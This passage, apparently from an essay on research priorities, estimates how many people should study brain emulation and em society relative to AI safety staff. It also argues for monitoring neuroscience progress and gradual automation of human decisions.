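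The main reason to move people out of work on emulation already applies, because other AI is far ahead. Interest should rise again if progress in other AI stopped for several years, or if emulation passed a test that it now fails. Suppose someone produced a working mouse emulation that formed new memories, and this was five times as likely if emulations come first as if they don't. The probability that emulations come first would rise from 1 to 4.8 per cent. The right number of people studying em society, relative to the 1,100 or so at AI safety organisations, would rise from about 11 to about 53 with logarithmic returns, and from none to three with square-root returns.

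These numbers apply to people preparing for a world in which emulations come first. Some of Hanson's analysis may be useful anyway, because employers can also copy AI agents cheaply. If his conclusions about wages and competition also hold for AI agents, that would be a reason to put more people on the economics of copied workers, even if no one ever emulates a brain.

Neither topic needs a large group to watch for such changes. Neuroscientists will keep publishing their results about emulation anyway, so one or two people could follow them and alert other researchers. Gradual automation needs more effort, because hardly anyone collects figures on how many important decisions people still make. If researchers stop trying to measure this, they could easily miss the evidence that should make them return to the topic.
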